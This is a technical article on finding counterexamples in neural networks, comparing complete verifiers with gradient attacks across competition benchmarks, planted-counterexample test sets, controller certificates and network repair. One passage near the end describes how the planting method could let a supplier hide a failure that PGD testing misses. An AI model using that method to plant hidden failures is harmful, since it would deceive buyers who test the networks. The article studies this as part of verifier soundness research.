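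α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 36 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. Ladner and colleagues' report gives no method specific to these networks, so either approach could explain the 36. With no proofs from any tool, the differences between the verifiers here are differences in how well they searched.

### When several conditions must fail together

PGD can also fail on a network without sign activations or local minima if a violation requires several conditions at once. For example, a counterexample to Property 2 on ACAS Xu must score "clear of conflict" above all four other advisories. The margin is then the largest of four numbers, and the gradient depends only on that one.

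Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

m = max(1 − 3x₁ + x₂, 1 + x₁ − 3x₂)

The lowest margin is −1, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. If PGD starts at (0.1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, it alternates forever between that point and (0, 0.1). At (0.1, 0), the second expression is larger, at 1.1, and PGD lowers it by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂, which leads to (0, 0.1). There the first expression is larger, at 1.1, and PGD lowers it by increasing x₁ and decreasing x₂, which leads back to (0.1, 0).

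Each step leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, so PGD succeeds only if the sum is already about 1 or more at the start. About one random start in eight meets this condition. If the attack follows the gradient of the sum of the two expressions instead of the gradient of the larger one, both inputs increase at every step, and the attack reaches a counterexample at (0.7, 0.6) after six steps.

The competition results do not show whether SuperSimple's nine misses on ACAS Xu have this cause, but seven of them are on property 2. The example shows that two PGD attacks with the same number of steps can perform very differently on the same problem if they minimise different quantities.

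### Earlier comparisons

An early comparison between a verifier and an attack also used ACAS Xu. ReluVal, a verifier that Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, repeatedly halves the input ranges and bounds the outputs on each piece. Wang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 40 ACAS Xu problems with violations. The attack found violations in 6 of them with 10 starting points and in 24 with 50. ReluVal found violations in all 40.

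The 2026 figures suggest that the 2018 result is weaker evidence for verifiers than it seemed. If NNV's simulation stage did find all 47 violations, these networks are easy to falsify by sampling, and the 2018 experiment mainly shows that the Carlini–Wagner attack, designed for small changes to images, suits ACAS Xu badly. The attack's success rate was still rising at 50 starting points, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would do with more.

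At that time, most attacks also handled only one kind of property, a classifier's robustness around a given input. David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer addressed this in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021) with DNNF, a tool that rewrites a general property as a set of robustness problems. It adds layers before the network that map a simple box onto the permitted inputs, and layers after it that turn the outputs into a choice between two classes, "property holds" and "property violated". An ordinary attack that changes the class then finds a counterexample. Shriver's 2026 entry, Agate, uses a similar transformation but combines all the subproblems into a single model.

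Guy Amir and colleagues (2023) trained several networks for the same control task and wanted to discard the ones likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their method uses a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair of networks over a set of inputs, and keeps the networks that agree with one another. When they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, the attacks sometimes underestimated the disagreement, and the method kept poor networks that it would otherwise have removed. An attack that falls short of the worst case can still find a violation when the violating region is large, but this method depends on finding the worst case itself.

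PGD's high success rate in the competition is also compatible with the many counterexamples it missed in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments. Most of those were only just within the permitted distance, and many competition problems have counterexamples that are much easier to find.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network and a permitted change of 0.012. The verifiers ran with default settings instead of the tuned ones that developers submit to the competition. The study shows how much verifiers differ on violated properties, but it has no separate attack as a baseline.

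The ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 had 2,500 instances. At least one of the three GPU-based verifiers returned SAT on 2,262 of them, but all three did so on only 1,048. At least one of the five CPU-based verifiers returned SAT on 946, and no instance was solved by all five.

### What each approach costs

The competition gives every tool a machine of the same price. SuperSimple used 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, while α,β-CROWN used 32 cores and an A10G graphics card. On CORA, both tools usually returned a counterexample in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the graphics card made little difference to finding easy violations.

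A verifier can even be faster on small networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances in roughly five minutes of computing time. SuperSimple spent six seconds or more on most of the 139 properties that hold, so it needed at least a quarter of an hour, and it settled fewer instances. These times exclude startup, which took at least 5.6 seconds per instance for α,β-CROWN and 3.6 seconds for SuperSimple. Someone checking many properties could avoid most of the startup time by loading the tool once.

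The results differ on networks that are hard to verify. On the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN needed several minutes for some of its proofs and left 22 of the 60 instances undecided. PGD found every counterexample that α,β-CROWN did, in at most 31 seconds each, so the longer search had no benefit for a user who wanted only counterexamples.

Once a strong attack has failed, finding each further counterexample takes much more computing time. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of 3,200 hard images, or about one per 35 hours of search if every failed search used its full hour. König's comparison of eight verifiers on dozens of image classifiers took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time, which includes the time spent on proofs as well as counterexamples.

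## Networks with planted counterexamples

A wrong UNSAT verdict is discovered only if someone finds an input that violates the property. On an ordinary network that may never happen, so some researchers build networks with known counterexamples.

### Perfect scores on the vision transformers

ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties in the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN and 89 more than Vibecheck, and no tool refuted any of these claims. Each refuted answer would have lowered ACT's score by 160 points, the 10 it had gained plus a 150-point penalty. Counterexamples to five of the properties would therefore have put it behind α,β-CROWN.

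ACT's other results give some reason for doubt. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100 and 2 on CORA, compared with 127 and 25, respectively, for α,β-CROWN. On the sheared digits, 64 properties hold and eight have counterexamples. ACT proved all 64, found one counterexample and was penalized on the other seven. These totals are consistent with ACT answering UNSAT on 71 of the 72 instances, but they would be the same if it had returned invalid counterexamples on those seven.

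Similarly, in 2023 Marabou reported a proof for every instance of the same benchmark, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites that episode to explain why its networks were built with hidden counterexamples. If a verifier claims a proof on one of these networks, running the network once on the planted input refutes it.

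### Hiding a counterexample from an attack

Most verifiers attack first, so an easily found violation would never test their proofs. The planted counterexample has to survive the attack. A network with one input between −1 and 1 shows how this can work:

m(x) = 0.5 − 510 (ReLU(x − 0.799) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.8) + ReLU(x − 0.801))

The three ReLUs cancel everywhere except between 0.799 and 0.801, so the margin is 0.5 outside that interval and dips to −0.01 at x = 0.8. The slope is zero outside the dip, so PGD cannot move unless it starts inside, and a random start has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Even if every start inside the dip succeeded, 1,000 restarts would all miss it about 37% of the time. If there were ten inputs and each had to start in such an interval, the chance per start would be one in 10³⁰.

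The width of the dip makes no difference to a complete verifier. Splitting on the three ReLUs divides the range into four intervals, with minimum margins of 0.5, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.5. A faulty verifier that skipped the two middle intervals would report UNSAT, and only someone who knew to try x = 0.8 would notice.

Zhou and colleagues get a similar effect by training. For each network they draw 20 random points with coordinates between −1 and 1, give each point a random label from two classes, and surround it with a box of permitted changes. In ten of the boxes they choose a random point near a corner to be the counterexample, with every coordinate within 2% of its limit. They plant no point in the other ten boxes, so that developers cannot assume every instance is SAT.

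Training then has two conflicting goals. The first is to make the network misclassify the planted points. The usual classification loss would keep widening the wrong class's lead, which makes the points easier for an attack to find, so Zhou and colleagues use a loss that drops to zero once the lead reaches 0.01. The second goal is to make the network classify everything else in the boxes correctly, for which they use adversarial training with PGD attacks of up to 150 restarts and 150 steps.

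Ordinary adversarial training uses only the latest attacked version of each input. Here, fixing the newest attack tended to undo the fixes for earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues train on the attacked inputs from the last 300 passes through the data. They tested this technique and the capped lead on four small convolutional networks, with five training runs for each. With both techniques, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted points stayed hidden, depending on the network. Without the capped lead, the averages were between 0 and 1.2, and with only the latest attack, no point stayed hidden.

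After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded the planted boxes in which either attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples on 26 networks. The networks are fully connected, convolutional or small vision transformers, and have 10 to 75 inputs. On two of them, Zhou and colleagues estimated how far a planted point was from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was about 1/1,900 of the permitted change on one network and 1/270 on the other, so the violations are very narrow in at least one direction.

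### The verifiers that proved false properties

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one splitting on activations and one splitting the input range. They also tested the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages, for the five networks that had any.

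| Network and permitted change | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN (activations / inputs) | NeuralSAT (activations / inputs) | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
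| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supported the transformers.

The false proofs on average pooling came from a single mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of each patch. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers used the planted test cases to fix the error.

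This case also shows a weakness in checking verifiers against each other. With activation splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all ten false proofs because they shared the faulty code. Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they compute their bounds independently.

Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it worked with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody had found the exact cause when Zhou and colleagues wrote their paper. A planted network can also help with this kind of search by providing a failing case for DelBugV, a debugging tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz. DelBugV starts with a network that triggers a verifier bug and shrinks it to a smaller one that still triggers the bug.

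### How often a verifier found the hidden point

The verifiers found few of the hidden points in the 2024 experiments. α,β-CROWN found 10 of the 206 with activation splitting and 7 with input splitting. NeuralSAT found 6 and 10 in the same two modes, and PyRAT found none. These counts are calculated from the averages that Zhou and colleagues report for each type of network.

Some of these successes seem to have come from splitting the inputs. On the two networks with sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN found four of the 11 hidden points when it split inputs and none when it split activations. If both modes began with the same attack, the difference must come from what followed. Splitting the input box would help an attack because it searches a smaller region from each new start.

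On one average-pooling network, α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the hidden counterexamples, depending on the random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starts of the verifier's built-in PGD attack. A different version of PGD could therefore still find some counterexamples that their own, much longer attack had missed.

### The competition versions

The α,β-CROWN team entered SoundnessBench in the competition. In 2025, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample for all 50 instances. With no provable instances in the set, a team that guessed the pattern could have avoided every penalty by never answering UNSAT. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two ReLU networks, one of them with residual connections, and includes properties that several tools proved. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

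| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Five tools besides SuperSimple proved 14 properties each, and PyRAT and CORA do not rely on α,β-CROWN's library for their bounds, so most likely 14 properties hold and 46 fail. If so, α,β-CROWN answered every instance and got one of the 46 wrong, either by claiming a false proof or by returning an invalid input. Without that error, it would have scored at least 590 points and finished first, ahead of Vibecheck with 530.

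Ladner and colleagues do not say how any tool found the planted points, but the totals give some evidence. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none. n2v proved nothing on this benchmark but found 14 counterexamples, so its successes probably came from its own PGD attack. If so, a better-tuned attack could find about a third of the planted points. α,β-CROWN found at least 31 more than n2v, which is stronger evidence that its bounds and splitting helped. Kaulen and colleagues describe a method that might have contributed, Clip-and-Verify, which was added to α,β-CROWN in 2025. It cuts away the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample, leaving a smaller region to search.

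α,β-CROWN's developers know how the points are planted, and that could have helped them tune their tool. But Zhou and colleagues published the training method, and Vibecheck, from a different group, found 39 of the same kind of counterexample. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

The organisers did not use the planted answers for scoring in 2026, so a wrong UNSAT verdict would have earned 10 points if every tool had missed the planted point. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will look into using known answers as the ground truth in future.

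### Logical formulas with known answers

For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generates random formulas with known answers and writes each one directly as a network, so nothing has to be hidden by training. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and consists of a list of clauses, each joining three variables, some of them negated, with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Ordinary satisfiability solvers settle formulas of this size almost instantly, so the correct verdicts are easy to obtain.

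Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), with 1 for true and 0 for false. One way to encode it, which uses as many ReLUs as Manino's networks do (one per clause and two per variable), is:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

y₂ = t(a) + t(b) + t(c), where t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

When every input is 0 or 1, the first ReLU in y₁ outputs 1 only if a, b and c are all 0, the only assignment that makes the first clause false. The second outputs 1 only if a and b are 1 and c is 0, which makes the second clause false. So y₁ reaches 1 exactly when both clauses are true. The function t rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so y₂ is zero only when every input is 0 or 1.

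A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 meets both conditions, so this formula gives a SAT instance. Without the second condition, every formula would give a SAT instance, because setting every variable to 0.5 always makes y₁ equal 1.

This construction suggests why PGD struggles. Lowering y₂ pushes each input towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, so a random start ends up at a more or less random assignment. The output y₁ often doesn't guide the search, because it is flat wherever fractional values already satisfy every clause. A few restarts will try all four assignments of two variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments.

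The 2026 results, with 50 instances of each kind, were:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 each | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

Eight tools found all 50 counterexamples, and only five proved all 50 of the other properties.

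The benchmark also tests how tools handle rounding. Since y₂ can't be negative, it is exactly zero in every counterexample. A verifier whose lower bound on y₂ is too high by a tiny rounding error would report UNSAT for a satisfiable formula. Such errors could explain some of SuperSimple's penalties, but so could inputs that are close to, but not exactly, 0 or 1.

### What the results say about ordinary networks

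A false proof on an artificial network is as serious as one on a real network, because the faulty code is the same. The mistake in auto_LiRPA would have affected any network whose pooling stride differed from its window width. Small synthetic networks are also better than large ones for exposing such mistakes, because the verifier has to finish before it times out to produce a false proof.

Passing the benchmark is much weaker evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues put deliberate errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured, on four convolutional networks, how large the errors had to be before the benchmark exposed them. One error shrank the box of permitted inputs and the bounds inside the network. Shrinking the box by 3% already puts every planted counterexample outside it, yet no false proof appeared until the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%. The other error randomly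 discarded some of the new cases after each round of splitting, and the benchmark did not expose it until the tools were discarding at least 38% of them.

Search time explains the second threshold. If each split creates two cases and the tool discards 40% of them, an average of 1.2 remain, so the search still grows, but slowly enough to finish on a small problem. With smaller errors, the tools probably ran out of time before reaching a wrong verdict. A subtle bug could therefore pass these tests and still produce a false proof on an easier network.

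The tests also cover only the operations in their networks. The competition version of SoundnessBench has no transformers, so it could not have tested ACT's claims on the ViT benchmark even if ACT had entered it in 2026. The 2024 collection includes two transformers with 20 hidden counterexamples, on which the 2023 version of Marabou gave 19 false proofs. Running ACT on those would be a quick check, although passing would not establish that its 77 extra answers are right.

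The number of planted points a verifier finds is not an estimate of how many violations PGD misses on ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues had to train for 5,000 passes against a long record of past attacks to keep the points hidden, and none stayed hidden on the networks where they tried ordinary adversarial training. Networks trained for other purposes are unlikely to develop violations that are so well hidden.

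However, a supplier could deliberately use the same method to make a network that passes a PGD test but fails at an input only the supplier knows. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this on random data with at most 75 inputs, so it is unclear how well it would work on a useful classifier. If it did work, a buyer who tested only with PGD would probably miss the flaw. A complete verifier would be more likely to find it, provided the network were small enough for the search to finish.

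## What engineers do with the counterexamples

Developers of neural controllers train on counterexamples so that the next version avoids them. Engineers also use counterexamples to repair finished networks and to audit systems before anyone relies on them. In most documented cases, an attack that uses little compute could supply the counterexamples, and the complete verifier was needed to show that none were left.

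### Controllers that come with a stability proof

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses a force to apply. To prove that it always brings the machine back to a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the controller runs. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine is certain to return. A counterexample is a state other than the target where V is not positive or does not fall.

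Suppose x is the machine's distance from its target, and x grows by 20% per step unless the controller pushes back with a force u between −0.5 and 0.5:

next x = 1.2x + u

Let V be |x| and require it to fall by more than 10% per step. With the controller u = −0.1x, x = 1 moves to 1.1 when it should move below 0.9, so it is a counterexample. If training on this state strengthens the controller to u = −0.5x, x = 1 moves to 0.7. Every other state between −1 and 1 also shrinks by 30%, so training on one counterexample corrects the whole range.

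Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, automated this loop. They train the controller together with a network that computes V, using gradient descent to reduce violations on the states collected so far. Then dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, searches the whole region for a violation. Any state it finds is added to the training data, and the loop ends when dReal returns UNSAT, at which point V is a proof of stability.

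dReal's UNSAT answers are reliable, but a state it returns may break the conditions only after the solver has loosened them slightly. Chang and colleagues keep these spurious candidates as extra training samples. They can't make the final proof wrong, because the proof depends only on the UNSAT answer.

| System | State variables | Training iterations | dReal's share of the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
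| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 430 | 2.3% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 610 | 0.5% |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 3,000 | 3.4% |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 4,000 | 7.1% |

The solver took only a small part of the time on these problems, so replacing it with a faster attack would have saved little time. The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller.

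The proofs leave out a small ball around the target, where rounding errors would dominate, so the proof for the two-link robot covers only states at distances between 0.1 and 0.5 from its balance point. For the ducted fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

### Attacks during training and a verifier at the end

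Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the verifier from the training loop. They generated all their training counterexamples with PGD. They ran α,β-CROWN only after training and never added the states on which it failed to the training data.

Each training round has three steps:

1. PGD looks for the lowest value of V on the edge of the box of states under study. This value, multiplied by a chosen factor, sets a level ρ, and the region to certify is the part of the box where V is below ρ.
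2. A second PGD run starts from random states in the box and looks for the worst violations inside that region.
3. Gradient descent updates the networks on all the counterexamples collected so far.

Restricting the search to states with V below ρ can exclude counterexamples that no controller can remove. If the box in the example above runs from −3 to 3, even the full force of −0.5 at x = 3 leaves the machine at 3.1, so x = 3 is a counterexample for every controller. Training that requires V to fall over the whole box would never finish. With ρ = 5/3, the state x = 3 lies outside the region, and the controller u = −0.5x, cut off at the force limit, meets the condition everywhere inside it.

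Yang and colleagues saw this on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. When they required V to decrease everywhere in the box, PGD could always find another counterexample during training. With the restricted condition, PGD soon stopped finding any.

Earlier methods shrank their region by keeping only the largest level set of V that fitted inside the box, but they did this after proving the condition over the whole box. If V is the squared distance from the target and the box is a square, that set is a circle covering 79% of the box, even when the controller is stable on the whole square.

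After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest ρ it can prove by halving an interval. If a proof fails, the next attempt uses a smaller ρ, so a failure shrinks the claimed region and leaves the controller as it is. The verification times were:

| System | What the controller observes | Dimensions to verify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
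| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The dimensions double for the pendulum that observes only its angle, because the proof must also cover the error in the controller's estimate of its state. If a training loop called the verifier 100 times and each call took 8.9 hours, the loop would run for 37 days. Calls that end in a counterexample usually finish sooner, but the estimate shows why PGD is attractive for larger systems. Yang and colleagues conclude that counterexamples that take little compute to find are good enough to guide training. They add L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to make the finished networks easier to verify.

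The final check is reliable only if it states the problem correctly. While comparing their verifier with an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming, Yang and colleagues found a mistake in that method's code for a six-dimensional aircraft model. The proof was supposed to leave out only states in which every coordinate was below 0.1 in absolute value. The code checked the smallest coordinate instead of the largest, so it left out every state in which any coordinate was below 0.1. In a six-dimensional box from −1 to 1, the correct rule excludes a millionth of the states and the mistaken one about 47%. After the earlier method's developers fixed the code, Yang and colleagues could not train it successfully on this aircraft model.

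Later work has kept the division of labour. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers for systems whose parameters vary, generates its counterexamples with PGD, citing the heavy computation that mixed-integer and SMT solvers require. *PolarNet* (2026) removes one source of counterexamples. In a continuous-time system, V cannot decrease at a point where its gradient is zero, so any such point away from the target is a counterexample. PolarNet's architecture gives V only one such point, whatever its weights.

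Verification is also getting faster. Kaulen and colleagues relay the α,β-CROWN team's statement that Clip-and-Verify more than halves the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

In the competition's LSNC benchmark, α,β-CROWN's developers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. In each instance, the verifier checks whether the stability condition holds on a ring of states where V lies between two values. A counterexample at V = 0.4 means that no region with a level above 0.4 can be certified with that V. An UNSAT verdict applies to the approximate quadrotor, so a proof about the real one would also need a bound on the approximation error.

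### Safety certificates with and without fine-tuning

A safety certificate guarantees less than a Lyapunov function. It marks a set of states as safe, and a proof has to show that no marked state breaks the safety constraint and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. A counterexample is a marked state that violates either condition.

Yujie Yang of Tsinghua University and four colleagues contributed such certificates to the competition as the cersyve benchmark. Their full toolkit trains a certificate in stages, with ordinary pre-training, training on attacked states, and training guided by a verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables and two networks, one pre-trained and one fine-tuned.

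The even split of verdicts in 2026 could mean that fine-tuning repaired every certificate. But nine tasks with two networks each would give 18 instances, and the benchmark has 12. This explanation therefore works only if the competition used both networks from six of the nine tasks, or another selection with the same balance.

The evidence about tools is firmer. SuperSimple, n2v and SobolBox found every counterexample but proved none of the six valid certificates. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12 instances. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof, and NNV completed only one. A developer with only a falsifier could have learned from just as many counterexamples, but would not have known which certificates were valid.

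### Repairing a network after training

Repair changes the weights of a trained network that breaks a property until the property holds, while keeping the network's performance as close as possible to the original. The usual method alternates between finding a counterexample and adjusting the weights to remove all the counterexamples found so far. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether this method works better with the worst counterexample or with the first one a tool finds.

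In theory, the worst counterexample is the safer one to use for repair. Take a model with a single weight θ that outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair should keep θ as small as possible. Starting from θ = 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1. Removing it sets θ to 1, which completes the repair in one step.

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample might return x = 1/6 instead. The repair then sets θ to 1/6, but larger inputs are still in violation. The verifier could go on to return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. The repair would never end, and θ would never get past halfway to the value it needs.

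Boetius and colleagues also proved that repair with worst counterexamples always ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. In these models a worst violation always occurs at some corner of the input box, and a box has finitely many corners. For full networks with bounded inputs, they could neither prove nor disprove that repair ends.

SpecRepair, the repair tool Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments, requires the output to clear the limit by at least 0.0001. This prevents endless repair in the one-weight example. Each repair step moves θ at least that far beyond the last counterexample, so the process finishes within 10,000 steps whatever the verifier returns. Boetius and colleagues also saw no sign of endless repair in their experiments, where failures came from time limits or from counterexamples that the tool could not remove.

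The experiments covered repairs of four kinds of network and compared four sources of counterexamples. Two of the sources were versions of the ERAN verifier, one that finds the worst violation and one that stops at the first. The other two started with a falsifier, either PGD or a global search tool called SpecAttack, and switched to the first-violation verifier when the falsifier found nothing more. The table gives the share of repairs that succeeded.

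| Networks | Repairs attempted | Worst violation | First violation | PGD, then verifier | SpecAttack, then verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

Searching for the worst violation often saved repair steps, but on the two larger kinds of network the extra time for each search usually outweighed the saving. Some repairs that used this search ran out of time on ACAS Xu and the digits. The source of the counterexamples had almost no effect on the quality of the repaired networks. The repaired digit classifiers had a median accuracy of 97.4% or 97.5% with every method, and the repaired ACAS Xu networks agreed with the originals on 99.6% of test inputs.

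Running PGD before the verifier was the fastest option in 70% of the digit repairs, and the first-violation verifier on its own was fastest in 26%. PGD found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier, and could find larger violations too. Ideally the verifier would have run only once, to confirm the repair, but it often found more counterexamples after PGD had stopped finding them.

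On ACAS Xu, PGD generally found nothing, even with ten random starts. This reflects the particular attack more than gradient search in general, since SuperSimple's PGD found 38 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations in 2026. SpecAttack did find counterexamples, about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the complete repairs sped up by much less. Using SpecAttack sometimes led to more repair steps, and sometimes left a network that took longer to verify.

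The ACAS Xu repairs test the method more than they improve the aircraft system. All 34 repairs concern property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. Boetius and colleagues also lacked the original training data, so they sampled inputs at random and used the unrepaired network's outputs as the reference.

Simple models may not need a verifier. A learned database index predicts where a key sits in a sorted list, and a guaranteed error limit determines how far from the prediction the database has to look. Boetius and colleagues studied indexes whose second stage consists of linear models with one input, so checking both ends of each input range settles whether the limit holds. They turned those checks into constraints and solved for the best weights directly. This method met an error limit of 100 positions on 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30%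 for Ouroboros, an older repair tool. It finds a solution whenever one exists, apart from a small allowance for rounding, so the remaining 28% of models could not meet the limit with any weights.

### Auditing engineered systems

An audit checks an existing network against properties its users care about. The competition includes several networks from real applications, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions of them. In the descriptions discussed below, no proposer reports that anyone changed a network because a verifier found a counterexample.

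**Aircraft maintenance.** Collins Aerospace supplied three convolutional networks that estimate how long a mechanical component will last, using sensor readings from several recent time steps. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when needed instead of on a fixed schedule. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much the estimate may move when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction when readings shift, or to stay within an expected range for given conditions.

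SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples in the 2026 competition but proved only one of the 45 valid properties. CORA proved all 45 and found no counterexamples. Running both would have solved the whole benchmark, as seven other tools did on their own.

Collins needs the proofs more than the counterexamples, because it wants to show certification authorities that a network has no unintended behaviour, and a search that finds no counterexample cannot prove that. It also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a 2023 report about formal methods for assuring learned systems. An engineer still has to judge the 17 violations, since a 40% change to several readings might indicate a broken sensor rather than a fault in the network.

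**Power grids.** Grid operators solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. The ML4ACOPF networks predict the solution from the demand at each point in the grid, and a second set of layers calculates how far the prediction violates the grid's physical limits. The limits cover power balance at each connection point, transmission line load, generator output and voltage. A counterexample is a pattern of demand for which the violation exceeds an agreed tolerance.

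A complete verifier made a clearer difference here. α,β-CROWN found twice as many counterexamples as n2v or SobolBox, although the proposers had tuned the problems to resist PGD. The proposers also note that their demand changes do not exactly follow physical laws.

As another safeguard, operators could run the layers that calculate the violation on the actual demand to check each prediction before using it, and fall back on an ordinary solver if the prediction fails. A verifier's answer is useful earlier, when they decide whether the network is reliable enough to install.

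A counterexample can also expose a mistake in the engineers' model of a network. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, linear formulas approximate an aircraft taxiing controller, and the one violation is a case where the controller's output differs from a formula by more than the allowed error. Engineers would naturally respond by increasing the allowed error for that formula, and the controller itself may be fine. Sampling and PGD were enough to find the violation, but only proofs can justify using the other 59 formulas in place of the controller.

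In some audits, every property holds. The NN4Sys benchmark covers networks used in computer systems to look up database records, estimate the size of query results and choose the quality of streamed video. Its properties limit the prediction error or require a larger input to give a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of them, so a falsifier would have found no counterexamples.

**Robot navigation.** Gradient attacks missed some of the endless loops that Marabou found, which is the strongest argument for using a complete verifier to find violations. To find a loop, an attack has to bring the robot back to exactly the same state, and probably very few inputs do that. Guy Amir and colleagues used a verifier to choose between trained controllers and discarded the bad ones, so they didn't have to work out how to repair them.

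The safeNLP benchmark is the competition's main language example. The verifier examines only its two small classifiers, not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers. One classifier recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other deals with medical queries where bad advice could cause harm.

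The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before a larger system handles them. If α,β-CROWN proved the property for a box of sentence representations, the filter would correctly classify every paraphrase inside that box. This is not guaranteed for a box with a counterexample, and a paraphrase that the proposers did not generate may fall outside every box.

Work on larger language models has started with proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen that works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain encloses everything a network could output, so it can prove that a bad output is impossible, but it does not by itself produce an input that causes one.
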